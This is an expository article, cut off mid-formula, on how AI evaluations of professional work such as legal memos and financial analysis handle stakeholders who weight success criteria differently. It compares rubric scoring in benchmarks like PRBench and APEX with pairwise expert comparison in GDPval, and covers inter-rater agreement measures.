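# Evaluating AI on professional tasks where stakeholders disagree about what success means

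## What makes success contested in professional work

Evaluations of AI on professional tasks measure how well a model does work that people normally pay professionals for, such as legal memos, financial models, product plans and designs. Some of this work can be checked against a right answer, such as the total a spreadsheet formula should return. But much of it, including legal memos, can only be judged as better or worse than the alternatives, and its stakeholders (the people who rely on it or live with its effects) often want different things from it. Anyone who publishes a score for such work has to decide whose idea of success to use.

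A hypothetical case shows how easily this becomes a problem. A company must decide whether to settle a lawsuit, and three AI models each write a memo of advice for its lawyer, finance director and head of communications. All three people judge the memos on legal accuracy, commercial usefulness and clarity, and they agree on every score out of 10. They differ only in how much weight they give each criterion. The lawyer gives legal accuracy a weight of 0.7, commercial usefulness 0.2 and clarity 0.1. In the same order, the finance director's weights are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, and the communications head's are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. A memo's total is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by its weight. Memo A scores 9, 3 and 6, so its total for the lawyer is 0.7 × 9 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 6 = 7.5.

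| Memo | Scores (legal, commercial, clarity) | Lawyer | Finance director | Communications head | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 3, 6 | 7.5 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| B | 6, 9, 3 | 6.3 | 7.5 | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| C | 3, 6, 9 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| D | 7, 7, 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

Among the first three memos, each is one stakeholder's best, another's second and the third's worst. Equal weights give all three memos 6.0, even though no stakeholder thinks they are equally good. If a company picked one at random, one stakeholder would get a memo they score at 4.2. Memo D, added later, scores 7 on every criterion, so every stakeholder gives it 7.0 regardless of their weights. All three rank it second among the four memos, and whether that makes it the best overall depends on the scoring method.

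Equal weighting can hide gains on individual criteria in real evaluations too. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhou and Shbita, 2026) calls tasks "ill-defined" when no fixed objective standard settles success. In one of its case studies, models turned plain-language descriptions into sequence diagrams, which show the messages passed between parts of a system. Adding examples to the prompt raised one small model's logic score from 67.71 to 80.58 and another's from 58.90 to 73.90. But the combined score, which weighted every criterion equally, fell, so it would have misled a user who cared mainly about logic.

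The invented case also simplifies matters by giving its three stakeholders the same list of criteria. Shrivastava and Aoyagui (2025), in *DICE*, argue that stakeholders should define some of the criteria themselves. Their example is a psychiatrist who wants a model to help with preliminary assessments and therefore cares whether it prevents harm and whether it flatters patients' beliefs. They leave accuracy off their list of qualities that matter everywhere, because many uses have no ground truth. In the arithmetic above, a criterion that only one person cares about gets a weight of zero from everyone else.

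### Four sources of disagreement

Judges rarely agree on every score. When two of them reach different verdicts on a memo, they may have seen different facts, interpreted a criterion differently, set different thresholds for meeting it, or weighed the criteria differently. Each of these differences calls for a different response, and only a difference in weights is a conflict over what success means.

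Stakeholders can disagree about success because they know different facts. For example, if only the lawyer knows that the company's insurer has to approve any settlement, the lawyer may mark down a memo that the finance director admires. The disagreement ends once both have the same information. Such gaps can be hard to spot. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) distinguishes obvious gaps, such as an absent image or a message cut off mid-word, from a grammatically complete question that lacks a necessary clinical variable. The second kind is the hardest and most realistic case. A client's brief can also seem complete while lacking a necessary fact.

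Judges with identical facts can still read a criterion differently. For example, they may disagree about whether "legal accuracy" covers only what a memo states or also a defence it leaves out. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three AI models checked 5,000 responses against OpenAI's published principles for how its models should behave. They similarly disagreed about whether a response that deliberately gave only part of the information had broken the principle of being factual. Most of their disagreements came from different interpretations of the principles, and few from oversight. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) found a similar problem among human annotators who label text. They often disagreed about a criterion called "Mandatory Requirement", mostly because its wording left out what the experts intended and each annotator had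 to invent a policy, a problem that better wording can fix.

Judges can also differ in how high they set the bar. A strict judge may take a point off every memo and rank them exactly as a lenient colleague does, yet disagree about which are good enough to use. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), the most lenient expert gave AI responses an average of 4.19 on a five-point scale and the strictest gave 3.64, a large and consistent gap. The study advises against simply subtracting each expert's average, because the experts also differed in how they thought the rated qualities related to one another. It also criticises averaging the experts' scores, because the midpoint matches no expert's clinical judgement. What looks like strictness can therefore be a difference in weights. The medical study of missing information found a comparable gap between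 two clinicians, who rated the same quality (appropriate uncertainty) at 0.52 and 0.70. They may have held different and defensible policies, one preferring to ask questions before advising and the other to give conditional safety advice straight away.

Stakeholders can also disagree about how much weight each criterion deserves. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* found another source of disagreement that persists even when each criterion is clear on its own. Its experts disagreed substantially more about sentences that fell under several categories than about sentences that fell under one. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorted the reasons why people prefer different answers from an AI model. Some disagreements arose because the request was vague and the answers reflected different valid interpretations of it. Others came down to taste, such as how much detail a person wants or how they like a text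 organised. A clearer request for "a good answer" would not have reconciled those people, though specifying the length might have.

Annotation researchers make a similar distinction. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement "noise" when it comes from lapses of attention, unclear guidelines or mistakes, and "signal" when judges have to draw on their own beliefs and experience. Plain inconsistency is noise, and it can add to disagreement from any of the four sources. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of this research, cite a finding that annotators contradict themselves about a quarter of the time. They also warn that the sources interact. For instance, annotators from different backgrounds can read an ambiguous text in systematically different ways. This interaction is probably the main practical weakness of the fourfold division,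 because a vague criterion lets stakeholders apply their own priorities without saying so.

Psychologists have a formal way to separate different priorities from unsteady judgement. Dhami and Olsson (2008), in *Evolution of the interpersonal conflict paradigm*, describe a theory that Kenneth Hammond proposed in 1965. Each person has a policy, roughly a set of weights on the available cues, and applies it more or less consistently. In its simplest form, the correlation between two people's judgements is

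agreement = G × R₁ × R₂

where G is the similarity of their policies and R₁ and R₂ are the consistency with which each person applies their own. Two finance directors with identical weights (G = 1) and a consistency of 0.8 each would agree only to the extent of 0.64. The theory calls this false disagreement: they differ in practice while agreeing in principle. False agreement is the reverse, and memo D produces something close to it. The three stakeholders all say 7.0 while holding quite different priorities, although here the cause is the evenness of the memo and not any lapse in consistency.

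In early experiments in this tradition, people who worked together brought their policies closer, but the amount of conflict hardly fell. They also became less consistent, because they dropped their old policies faster than they adopted the new ones.

Hammond meant the theory for disagreements in understanding, not in values, but the same weight can reflect either. The lawyer may put 0.7 on legal accuracy because they believe that legal errors lose cases, which is a prediction that evidence could change. Or the lawyer may simply care more about being right in law than about the cost.

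### How far professional tasks are "wicked"

The best-known account of problems without correct answers comes from city planning. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber argued that social problems are "wicked", meaning tricky and unruly, while engineering problems are mostly "tame". They listed ten features of wicked problems, of which the most often quoted is that solutions are good or bad, not true or false.

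That feature fits the settlement memo, and so do several others. Nobody can list all the memos a competent adviser might write. There is also no final test of the advice, because the company will either settle or fight and will never learn what the other choice would have cost. The way a memo explains the problem shapes the remedy, so a memo that treats the lawsuit as a threat to the company's reputation will recommend different things from one that treats it as a legal risk. Uniqueness fits only partly, because every lawsuit has its own facts, but lawyers reuse doctrine, and an evaluator can collect a hundred settlement memos and look for patterns.

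The remaining features mostly fall away, because a professional task has edges. Wicked problems have no definitive formulation, whereas a client's brief states a question, if sometimes badly. They have no stopping rule, whereas a memo has a deadline. Each is a symptom of some other problem, and the lawsuit may well be a symptom of careless contracts, but nobody has asked the memo to cure that. Rittel and Webber's planner gets one attempt and has "no right to be wrong", because mistakes land on other people. A model can redraft before anyone acts, and a poor memo in a test harms no one. (Once a company acts on the advice, that last comfort disappears.)

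Later scholars treat wickedness as a matter of degree. Head (2022), in *Wicked Problems in Public Policy*, describes it as a mix of complexity, uncertainty and divergence in values, each of which can be low or high. The memo case has little complexity, some uncertainty and a great deal of divergence in values. In Head and Alford's typology, a problem is "politically complex" when its solution is known but values conflict, and it becomes wicked only when the solution is also unknown. By that standard, judging four finished memos with agreed scores is a milder problem than writing one. Some critics would drop the concept altogether. Head reports Hoppe's objection that intractability comes from how the political actors behave, not from the problem itself.

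*The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) offers evaluators a more useful test. A problem is well structured to the extent that, among other things, it has a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it. In the example, the lawyer, the finance director and the communications head each have a set of weights as the criterion and multiplication as the way to apply it. The task is therefore well structured for each of them but badly structured for the company, which has no agreed set of weights.

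Levine's *can AI solve “wicked problems”?* gives three reasons why wicked problems resist solution: people lack knowledge, they face moral choices, and someone has to have the standing to decide. More capable AI models plainly help with the first. But choosing among the three sets of weights is a question of morality and standing, and the company can't determine whose priorities should win by gaining more knowledge.

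### Measuring agreement

Evaluators usually measure disagreement before they try to explain it. Inter-rater agreement is how often, or how closely, independent judges' verdicts on the same work match. The raw percentage can mislead. In an example from Artstein (2012), two psychiatrists assess 1,000 patients. Both call the same 990 patients normal, and each calls a different five of the remaining ten paranoid. They agree 99% of the time, but there is no evidence that either can recognise paranoia.

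Chance-corrected measures deal with this by asking how far agreement exceeds what arbitrary labelling would produce. If Aₒ is the observed agreement and Aₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

kappa = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement: it is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It also copes with missing verdicts and can count a near miss on a numerical scale as less serious than a wide one.

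A small example in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) shows how much correcting for chance agreement can matter. Two judges, Meg and Owen, each give ten items a 0 or a 1. If a 1 means "I would accept this memo", Meg accepts two memos, Owen accepts four, and they agree on six of the ten, or 60%. Their 20 verdicts contain 14 rejections and 6 acceptances, so two verdicts drawn at random from that pool would differ 44.2% of the time, compared with 40% for Meg and Owen. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.40/0.442, or 0.095, which is barely better than chance.

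The two common kappas define chance agreement differently. Cohen's kappa uses each judge's own rate of acceptance and comes to 0.091 for Meg and Owen. Fleiss' kappa pools their rates and comes to 0.048. A report is therefore incomplete if it doesn't specify which kappa it uses, as Artstein (2017) notes in *Inter-annotator Agreement*. Researchers in computational linguistics commonly treat values above 0.8 as reliable and accept somewhat lower ones in certain circumstances. For comparison, the three AI models that checked responses against OpenAI's principles had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, and each pair of models agreed between 68% and 77% of the time.

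A respectable agreement coefficient can also hide low agreement on some of the items. Artstein describes four annotators who rated the coherence of a computer character's replies and reached an alpha of 0.786 overall, but only 0.097 on the replies where the character dodged the question. The overall figure was high because the annotators could tell dodges from real answers, even though they couldn't tell better dodges from worse ones. Including a few very bad memos in a set will raise the judges' overall agreement in the same way, even if they agree little about the rest.

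A coefficient also doesn't show where disagreement comes from. The three stakeholders give memos A, B and C identical scores on each criterion, so alpha for each criterion is 1. Alpha for their weighted totals is −0.33, worse than chance, because whichever memo one stakeholder ranks first, another ranks last. An evaluator who saw only the totals might conclude that the stakeholders were careless and send them for training, when they differ only in how they weight the criteria.

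Evaluators have five main ways to turn judgements like these into a result. With a rubric, graders check the work against each of a set of written criteria, usually with points attached. In pairwise comparison, a judge compares two pieces of work and picks the better one. An acceptance test checks whether a client would take the work as it stands. In separate reporting, evaluators list each stakeholder's verdict without combining them. With agreed weights, the stakeholders settle how much each criterion counts before they see any work, and the evaluator then computes a single total.

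## The case for scoring against written criteria

A lawyer, a finance director and a communications head could each give a settlement memo "7 out of 10" without explaining why. A rubric makes them write down their criteria before grading starts, so anyone can read the standard, including the people who build the models. A memo that scores badly comes back with a list of the items it missed. Someone who disputes the score can then argue about a specific item instead of an overall impression. For example, they might argue that the grader misread the memo when checking whether it "states the deadline for filing a defence", or that this item doesn't belong in the rubric.

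Universities adopted rubrics for much the same reasons. *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009) describes a steady move since the mid-1990s from judging student work as a whole to judging it separately on each criterion. The move was meant to make grades less arbitrary and to show students the grounds for them, though Sadler thinks it was largely a mistake. Researchers who evaluate AI now make a similar case. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, lists four properties that distinguish a rubric from a bare score: its criteria are readable in ordinary language, they have an explicit structure, each stands alone, and a second evaluator can check each one independently.

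*PRBench*, from the data company Scale AI, was the largest public set of rubrics for finance and law when it appeared in November 2025. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) object to leaderboards that rank models by users' preferences, because the results are noisy and don't show a developer what to fix. Their rubric scores reveal differences between models that overall scores would hide. GPT-5 led on legal accuracy, but Grok 4 Fast led by a wide margin on disclosing risks and ethical limits. On a cluster of criteria about corporate and international tax law, GPT-5 scored 0.64 and Grok 4 only 0.16, a difference a tax department would want to know about.

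### How PRBench's experts wrote their rubrics

Akyürek and colleagues recruited 182 professionals. The legal experts had law degrees, and the finance experts had a master's degree, the CFA qualification for investment analysts or at least six years' experience. They wrote 1,100 tasks, 600 in finance and 500 in law, based on questions they had asked chatbots or that clients commonly bring them. In about 30% of the tasks, the expert first talked with a chatbot for several turns to build up context. The expert then wrote 10 to 30 criteria for the final answer to each task, for a total of 19,356.

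Each criterion is a statement that is either true or false of an answer, with a nonzero whole-number weight from −10 to +10. Experts first chose one of six levels of severity and then a weight within that level's range, a procedure meant to make the weights less erratic.

| Level | Weight | What it means for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Critically important | +8 to +10 | Fails to address the question without it |
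| Important | +4 to +7 | Gains depth, accuracy or completeness |
| Slightly important | +1 to +3 | Gains an optional refinement |
| Slightly detrimental | −1 to −3 | Has a minor flaw or goes off on a tangent |
| Detrimental | −4 to −7 | Has a significant error but remains broadly valid |
| Critically detrimental | −8 to −10 | Is invalid, harmful or unethical |

The experts also followed five rules. Each criterion had to be correct, test a single thing, and contain all the information a grader would need. Most readers had to be able to agree on whether an answer met it. As a set, the criteria had to cover everything a perfect answer would contain without overlapping, so that no answer lost points twice for one mistake. These rules would exclude "the memo is persuasive" but allow "the memo estimates the damages if the company loses".

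One of the sample tasks concerns a client in New Hampshire who filmed a police officer searching the client's house without a warrant and is now charged with felony wiretapping. The client's lawyer asks for the best pretrial strategy. An answer earns 10 points if it cites *Glik v. Cunniffe* as the prevailing law in that federal circuit, and 3 if it suggests putting the arguments to the prosecutor before filing a motion to dismiss. It loses points if it mentions *State v. Gerring*. Because these criteria are written down, a defence lawyer who disagrees with the scoring can identify the specific criterion they dispute.

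A second expert reviewed and edited each task, software checked the criteria against the design rules, and staff inspected a random subset. Independent experts then marked "agree" or "disagree" on whether each criterion was well constructed, accurate and relevant to the task, and gave a written reason. They agreed 93.9% of the time.

That figure measures whether reviewers accepted that the criteria belonged in the rubrics, not whether they agreed on how much each should count. The weights can matter a lot, as in the sample finance task, which asks how a bank should keep its liquidity ratio from failing under stress. Adding up the published weights, criteria labelled "practical utility" carry 75 of the 124 available points, while financial accuracy carries 10 and showing the working carries 16. A treasurer might want exactly that balance, but an auditor probably would not. The process that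 produced the criteria has no step in which the two could negotiate the weights. That would take a method in which stakeholders agree on the weights first.

Experts also disagreed when grading the answers. For 101 tasks, two experts marked whether answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met each criterion, and their Cohen's kappa was 0.589. AI judges agreed with the experts about as well, with average kappas of 0.603 for o4-mini and 0.605 for GPT-4.1, though only 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini because it was cheap. All of these values are well below the usual 0.8 threshold for reliability. Even with a rule that most readers should agree on each item, one liquidity criterion requires an answer to explain "the concept of a collateral upgrade", and two careful people can differ about whether half a sentence does that. The similar kappas show that the AI judge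 disagrees with each expert about as often as the experts disagree with each other, but they don't prove that it is right.

### From verdicts to a score

Once a judge has marked every criterion, the score for one answer is

score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

Suppose a rubric has three criteria for things an answer should do, worth +10, +6 and +3, and one for a serious error, worth −8. An answer that meets the +10 and +3 criteria but makes the error totals 10 + 3 − 8 = 5. The positive weights add up to 19, so the answer scores 5/19, or 0.26.

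An answer that makes the error and does nothing right scores −8/19, or −0.42. PRBench averages a model's scores over all the tasks, then replaces the mean with zero if it is negative, a step called "clipping". Because clipping comes after averaging, a harmful answer can cancel credit that the model earned elsewhere. For example, if a model's only two answers score 0.26 and −0.42, their mean is −0.08, which is clipped to 0. Clipping each answer first would give a mean of 0.13, because the harmful answer would count the same as a blank one.

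For comparisons between categories of criteria, Akyürek and colleagues use a different formula, because on some tasks a category contains only negative criteria and the ordinary formula has nothing to divide by. They rescale the total between the lowest and highest that the rubric allows:

rescaled score = (total − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

In the example the lowest possible total is −8 and the highest is 19, so the same answer gets (5 + 8)/(19 + 8) = 13/27, or 0.48.

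The gap between 0.26 and 0.48 comes only from the choice of formula, and the expert's wording can produce it too. If the expert had written the last criterion as "avoids the error", worth +8, the ordinary formula would also have given 13/27. Rescaling removes this dependence on phrasing, but it also raises the score of a blank page, which makes no errors, from 0 to 8/27, or 0.30. So a reader shouldn't take a score of 0.5 from any rubric to mean "half as good as it should be" without knowing which formula produced it.

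### Design choices that change the result

Graders can answer yes/no questions, as in PRBench, or rate each quality on a scale. The best evidence here for yes/no questions comes from *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025), in which a team at Google replaced rating scales with larger sets of yes/no questions for judging answers about conditions such as diabetes. Raters agreed with each other significantly more. The longer list took people too much time, so the team had a language model drop the questions that didn't apply to a given answer. The model identified the relevant questions with an accuracy of only 0.77, but the shorter list kept the improvement in agreement and took about half as long as the rating scales.

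The team also tested whether the scores responded to quality. For 141 people with metabolic conditions, a model answered health questions once with the person's full data and once with key measurements withheld. Automated yes/no grading reliably gave lower scores to the answers written without those measurements, while the gap on the rating scales was smaller and inconsistent. Metwally and McDuff concede that the finer gradations of a scale are sometimes useful. The clarity of the settlement memo is one example. Graders can answer yes or no to whether the recommendation comes on the first page, but how easily a busy director can follow the reasoning is a matter of degree. If that were split into ten small questions, graders might end up agreeing about something slightly different from clarity.

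A rubric can also cover a single task or a whole class of tasks. APEX, the benchmark in *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025), has 400 cases in investment banking, consulting, law and medicine, each with its own rubric. The paper compares the criteria to unit tests, the small pass/fail checks that programmers run on code. In one sample case, about an investment firm considering buying a distributor of heating and cooling supplies, all ten criteria are numbers. One is a net annual return of 29.79% in the first scenario, for which the grader accepts anything from 29.49% to 30.09%.

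APEX scores a model by the percentage of criteria it meets, with no weights, so whoever decides how many criteria to write about each topic also decides how much that topic counts. If a memo rubric has six criteria on law and two on clarity, law counts three times as much. Between two versions of the benchmark, the average number of criteria per case fell from 29 to 15, partly because the team removed surplus criteria from existing cases. Any such cut changes how much each topic counts unless it removes the same proportion of criteria from every topic.

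XpertBench's stated design is nearly the opposite. *Xpertbench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,346 tasks from ByteDance's network of experts, in fields from law to education. A language model drafts each rubric, then an expert reworks it, labels each item essential, important or optional, and gives each item a weight from 1 to 10. The rubrics don't deduct points, so an item about a mistake is phrased as "must not" and earns points when the answer avoids the mistake. In practice, the weights don't always vary. All 13 items in the sample law rubric are worth 7 points, which amounts to APEX's equal weighting. Three of them are "must not" items, so the rubric, read literally, would give a blank page 23%.

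Publishing the samples at least lets outsiders find faults like these. Another XpertBench sample pairs a task about writing a dialogue between Confucius and Socrates with a rubric for a lesson on reading digital clocks, presumably through a slip in preparing the appendix. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) names the common faults. One is a missing requirement, as when the task is a 200-word email with a subject line and the rubric covers only tone and grammar. Another is "miscalibrated weighting", where the points don't match the importance of what the task requires. The second diagnosis assumes that the task determines what is important, which isn't true of a request for advice on whether to settle a lawsuit.

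XpertBench avoids some of this difficulty because Liu and colleagues excluded tasks that depended on subjective preference. This is a sensible way to get consistent grading, but it also means that much of the evidence that rubrics work comes from tasks on which people disagree least about success.

### Errors that no other points can offset

PRBench uses a weight of −8 or below for errors that make an answer fundamentally invalid. Yet the worked example contained such an error and still scored 0.26. Many professionals would object that good formatting can't make up for advice that loses the case. *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether models notice the real problem in a piece of knowledge work, illustrates the objection with a financial model that uses the wrong discount rate, which does harm however well it reads. KWBench therefore gives zero to any answer that fails a mandatory criterion.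 An answer that passes them all starts at 0.40 and can earn up to 0.35 more for good-to-have criteria and 0.25 for ideal ones. Each mandatory criterion must name the failure it prevents. For instance, a plan for a potentially litigious employee must set only goals the employee can meet alone, because otherwise the employee could blame colleagues for any missed goals.

Other benchmarks differ in how heavily they penalize an answer that fails an essential requirement. *Bank-World* (2026) sets an answer's weighted score to zero if it fails any mandatory requirement. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), which covers software engineering, instead caps the score of a change that lacks an essential property, for example at 0.60. The paper argues that pass/fail grading would squeeze most models into a narrow band of scores, while ordinary partial credit would let such a change score well. *DeliverBench* (2026)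 combines deductions with separate fatal checks that carry no points. *GDP.xlsx* (2026) is the strictest, ranking models on spreadsheet tasks by how often they meet every criterion.

These rules can rank the same two memos in opposite orders. For example, two memos might be scored on the same four criteria, with schemes that have no deductions awarding 8 points for avoiding the error instead. The first memo meets all three positive criteria but makes the serious error. The second meets only the +10 criterion and avoids the error.

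| Scoring rule | Thorough but flawed | Thin but sound |
|---|---|---|
| PRBench's deductions | 11/19 = 0.58 | 10/19 = 0.53 |
| XpertBench's weights, no deductions | 19/27 = 0.70 | 18/27 = 0.67 |
| APEX's equal points | 3/4 = 0.75 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Cap of 0.60 for the error | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Zero for the error | 0 | 0.67 |
| All criteria or nothing | 0 | 0 |

The flawed memo wins under the first three rules and loses when the error caps its score or reduces it to zero. Those stricter rules seem closer to how people treat work they rely on, since a client who finds the wrong limitation period in a memo is unlikely to feel that the rest makes up for it. But a mandatory criterion gives a veto to whoever sets it, and someone has to decide which stakeholders get one. If every legal error is fatal, the lawyer's priorities override everyone else's, regardless of how the other criteria are weighted.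 The finance director could make an equally good case for treating a wrong damages estimate as fatal.

An evaluator can partly avoid choosing between partial credit and all-or-nothing scoring by publishing both. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, uses weighted partial credit to rank models and a separate all-or-nothing score to show how often a person could use the answer without correcting it. An answer with a wrong core conclusion gets zero on both.

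### Criteria that appear only during grading

All of these designs depend on experts being able to say what they want before they see the answers. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found reasons to doubt that they can. They gave nine software practitioners a tool that suggests criteria, has the user rate a model's outputs as good or bad, and builds automatic checks to match those ratings. The task was to extract the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets.

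Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two first required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but wanted to relax this to most entities after seeing how the outputs varied. Another participant hadn't considered whether "#Nike" in a tweet should count as "Nike" until both versions turned up. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift". People need criteria to grade outputs, but they discover their criteria by grading. They conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before grading.

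Nine people extracting names from tweets is weak evidence for such a general conclusion, although anyone who has marked essays will recognise the experience. Drift also may not always improve the criteria. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) studied domain experts and lay users writing criteria before and after seeing outputs, and found that some themes faded once people had seen concrete examples. They may have learned what they cared about, or they may just have been reacting to that particular batch. Similarly, the people who wrote the proper-noun rule may have realised it was too strict, or they may have lowered their standard to what the model could manage. Fixing criteria in advance helps protect against lowering the standard in this way.

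Sadler's objection would hold even if graders never changed their minds. Sadler distinguishes the qualities of a piece of work, such as clarity, from its quality as a whole, and argues that grading criterion by criterion often misses special characteristics that a skilled overall judgement would catch. If so, two error-free graders, one using each method, would give many works different grades. Sadler makes an exception for work whose value depends only on measurable criteria, such as a technical design that only has to be effective, efficient and robust. The APEX case about the heating distributor looks like such an exception. The settlement memo doesn't, since its writer could satisfy every item on a list and still misjudge what the other side wants. Experiments that compare rubrics with overall judgements can test how often this happens.

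Rubric designers have replied by letting part of the rubric depend on the answer. *JADE* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this for reports on finding suppliers, a task with many acceptable answers. Experts first wrote 17 reusable sets of checkpoints, covering matters such as regulatory compliance. The type of question determines which sets apply, so the same question always gets the same standard, and a language model turns them into yes/no items. A model then draws up a second list from each report's factual claims and inferences. An AI agent checks the facts on the web, and a judge marks the other items 0, 0.5 or 1. If a conclusion depends on a fact that fails the check, the conclusion gets no credit. One report converted a price range from Canadian to US dollars at a materially wrong rate, so its pricing argument got no credit.

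JADE multiplies each report's reasoning score by its evidence score to get the final score. Unlike PRBench, it first sets any negative reasoning score to zero. Otherwise, more reliable evidence would lower the final score of a report whose reasoning score was negative.

On 180 reports graded by five experts, JADE's scores had a correlation of 0.858 with the experts', compared with 0.667 for an AI judge giving a single overall score. JADE combines experts' reusable checkpoints with checks drawn from each report, and Lin and colleagues also tested these parts separately. A generated checklist with neither part reached 0.769. Adding only the report-specific checks raised that to 0.786, while adding only the experts' checkpoints raised it to 0.844. Most of the improvement over the generated checklist therefore came from standards that experts had written before seeing any report. This supports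 preset criteria more than it supports adapting criteria to each answer to deal with drift.

The reusable checkpoints also took less than 15 person-days of expert work. The medical benchmark HealthBench, whose scoring formula PRBench borrowed, needed 262 physicians over 11 months to write criteria for each case. But general principles missed much of what the physicians had asked for. When a model summarised the physicians' criteria into reusable principles, scores based on those principles had a rank correlation of only 0.228 with scores from the physicians' own checklists. The correlation rose to 0.530 after the researchers removed the most divergent fifth of the cases, whose checklists depended on details such as exact doses. Patients would presumably want the grader to check those details.

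*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) addresses criteria drift more directly. It proposes collecting several attempts at a task, finding where they differ, and checking whether the rubric covers each difference. In its example, a user wants a "Total" column added to one sheet of a workbook and the other sheets left alone. One attempt enters formulas, a second enters the same totals as fixed numbers, and a third enters formulas but restyles a heading on another sheet. A reasonable rubric would check for the column, the correct totals and no changes elsewhere. It would score the first two attempts equally, although only the formulas will update when the sales figures change. It also doesn't specify whether restyling counts as a change. Both faults are hard to see until someone reads the rubric alongside the attempts.

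The method looks for four kinds of defect: criteria that fail good work, differences between answers that no criterion covers, criteria that every attempt passes or every attempt fails, and criteria that a judge can't settle from the evidence. A criterion that every attempt passes may still be worth keeping if it guards against something serious. A model repairs the defects, and the rubric is then frozen. This way, the rubric reflects what people learn from reading answers, and all later answers are graded against the same standard.

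On 259 spreadsheet tasks, rubrics from this process passed 29.5% of wrong outputs, compared with 42.6% for rubrics that the same model wrote from only the task and the source workbook. The process also had access to the difference between the starting workbook and a reference solution, so the comparison isn't a clean test of the idea. When the process used only one attempt per task, the rubrics performed about the same before and after repair. Attempts from three different models exposed faults that a single attempt had missed. AI reviewers examined 19 of the resulting repairs and judged 11 to be improvements, 4 neutral and 4 harmful. They also found that the reference solution was wrong in 11 of the 19 cases.

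Some of the harmful repairs allowed a mistake that all three models had made. Comparing attempts can't reveal an omission they all share. If every AI memo left out the insurer's right to approve a settlement, for example, the comparison wouldn't suggest a criterion about it. A human expert who knows the business might still think of it in advance.

Differences between attempts also don't show which is better. Nearly anyone would prefer the spreadsheet whose totals update. But if one settlement memo recommends an early apology and another recommends admitting nothing, the comparison shows that a criterion is missing, and the communications head and the lawyer would give the points for it to different memos.

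## The case for comparing two pieces of work directly

An evaluator can also use pairwise comparison without written criteria, asking a judge only which of two settlement memos is better. This answers Sadler's objection to grading by criteria, because the judge can consider qualities that nobody thought to include in a rubric. It also makes criteria drift easier to handle, because a judge who notices a new kind of fault in the tenth pair can consider it immediately, although the first nine verdicts will still reflect the older standard.

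The American psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out the theory behind direct comparison in 1927. He proposed that each object makes an impression on a person, and that the strength of the impression varies somewhat from one look to the next. A person asked to choose between two objects picks whichever makes the stronger impression at that moment. The closer two memos are in quality, the more often the choice between them flips, so the share of choices each memo wins measures how far apart they are without anyone having to score either one. In the simplest version, the variation follows a bell curve, and a memo that wins 84% of the time is one standard deviation better.

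Schools and exam boards use the same idea, which they call "comparative judgement". Teachers choose the better of two essays, and software turns many such choices into a scale. The main argument for it is that people compare work more reliably than they mark it, because a strict marker and a lenient one can still pick the same essay. Asking judges only to choose between responses would largely remove a gap in strictness like the one among the mental health experts, but not a difference in how judges weight the criteria. The lawyer would still prefer memo A, and the finance director memo B.

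### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applies pairwise comparison to professional work on a large scale. It covers 44 occupations with high total wages and mostly digital work, including lawyers, nurses and film editors, from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the deliverable a professional produced in response. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and the headline results come from those.

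Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts from the relevant occupation compared each attempt with the human's deliverable. The experts saw the request, the files and the unlabelled deliverables, and gave written reasons for their choices. They classed each AI deliverable as better than, as good as, or worse than the human's, according to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025). The task writers also supplied rubrics to make grading more consistent.

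Grading one model takes 1,980 comparisons, nine on each of 220 tasks. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so the total is about as many hours as a full-time employee works in a year. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, from September 2025, with experts rating 47.6% of its deliverables as better than or as good as the human's. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reports higher rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

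All of GDPval's expert graders work in the occupation they grade. Lawyers judge the legal work, for example, without input from the clients who would have to act on it. The win rate therefore measures success as fellow professionals see it. For the settlement memo, that would be the view of only one of the three stakeholders.

### What 71% agreement means

Patwardhan and colleagues measured agreement with a formula of their own. Each verdict H is 1 if the grader prefers the model's deliverable, 0 if the grader prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders of the same deliverable,

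agreement = average of 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

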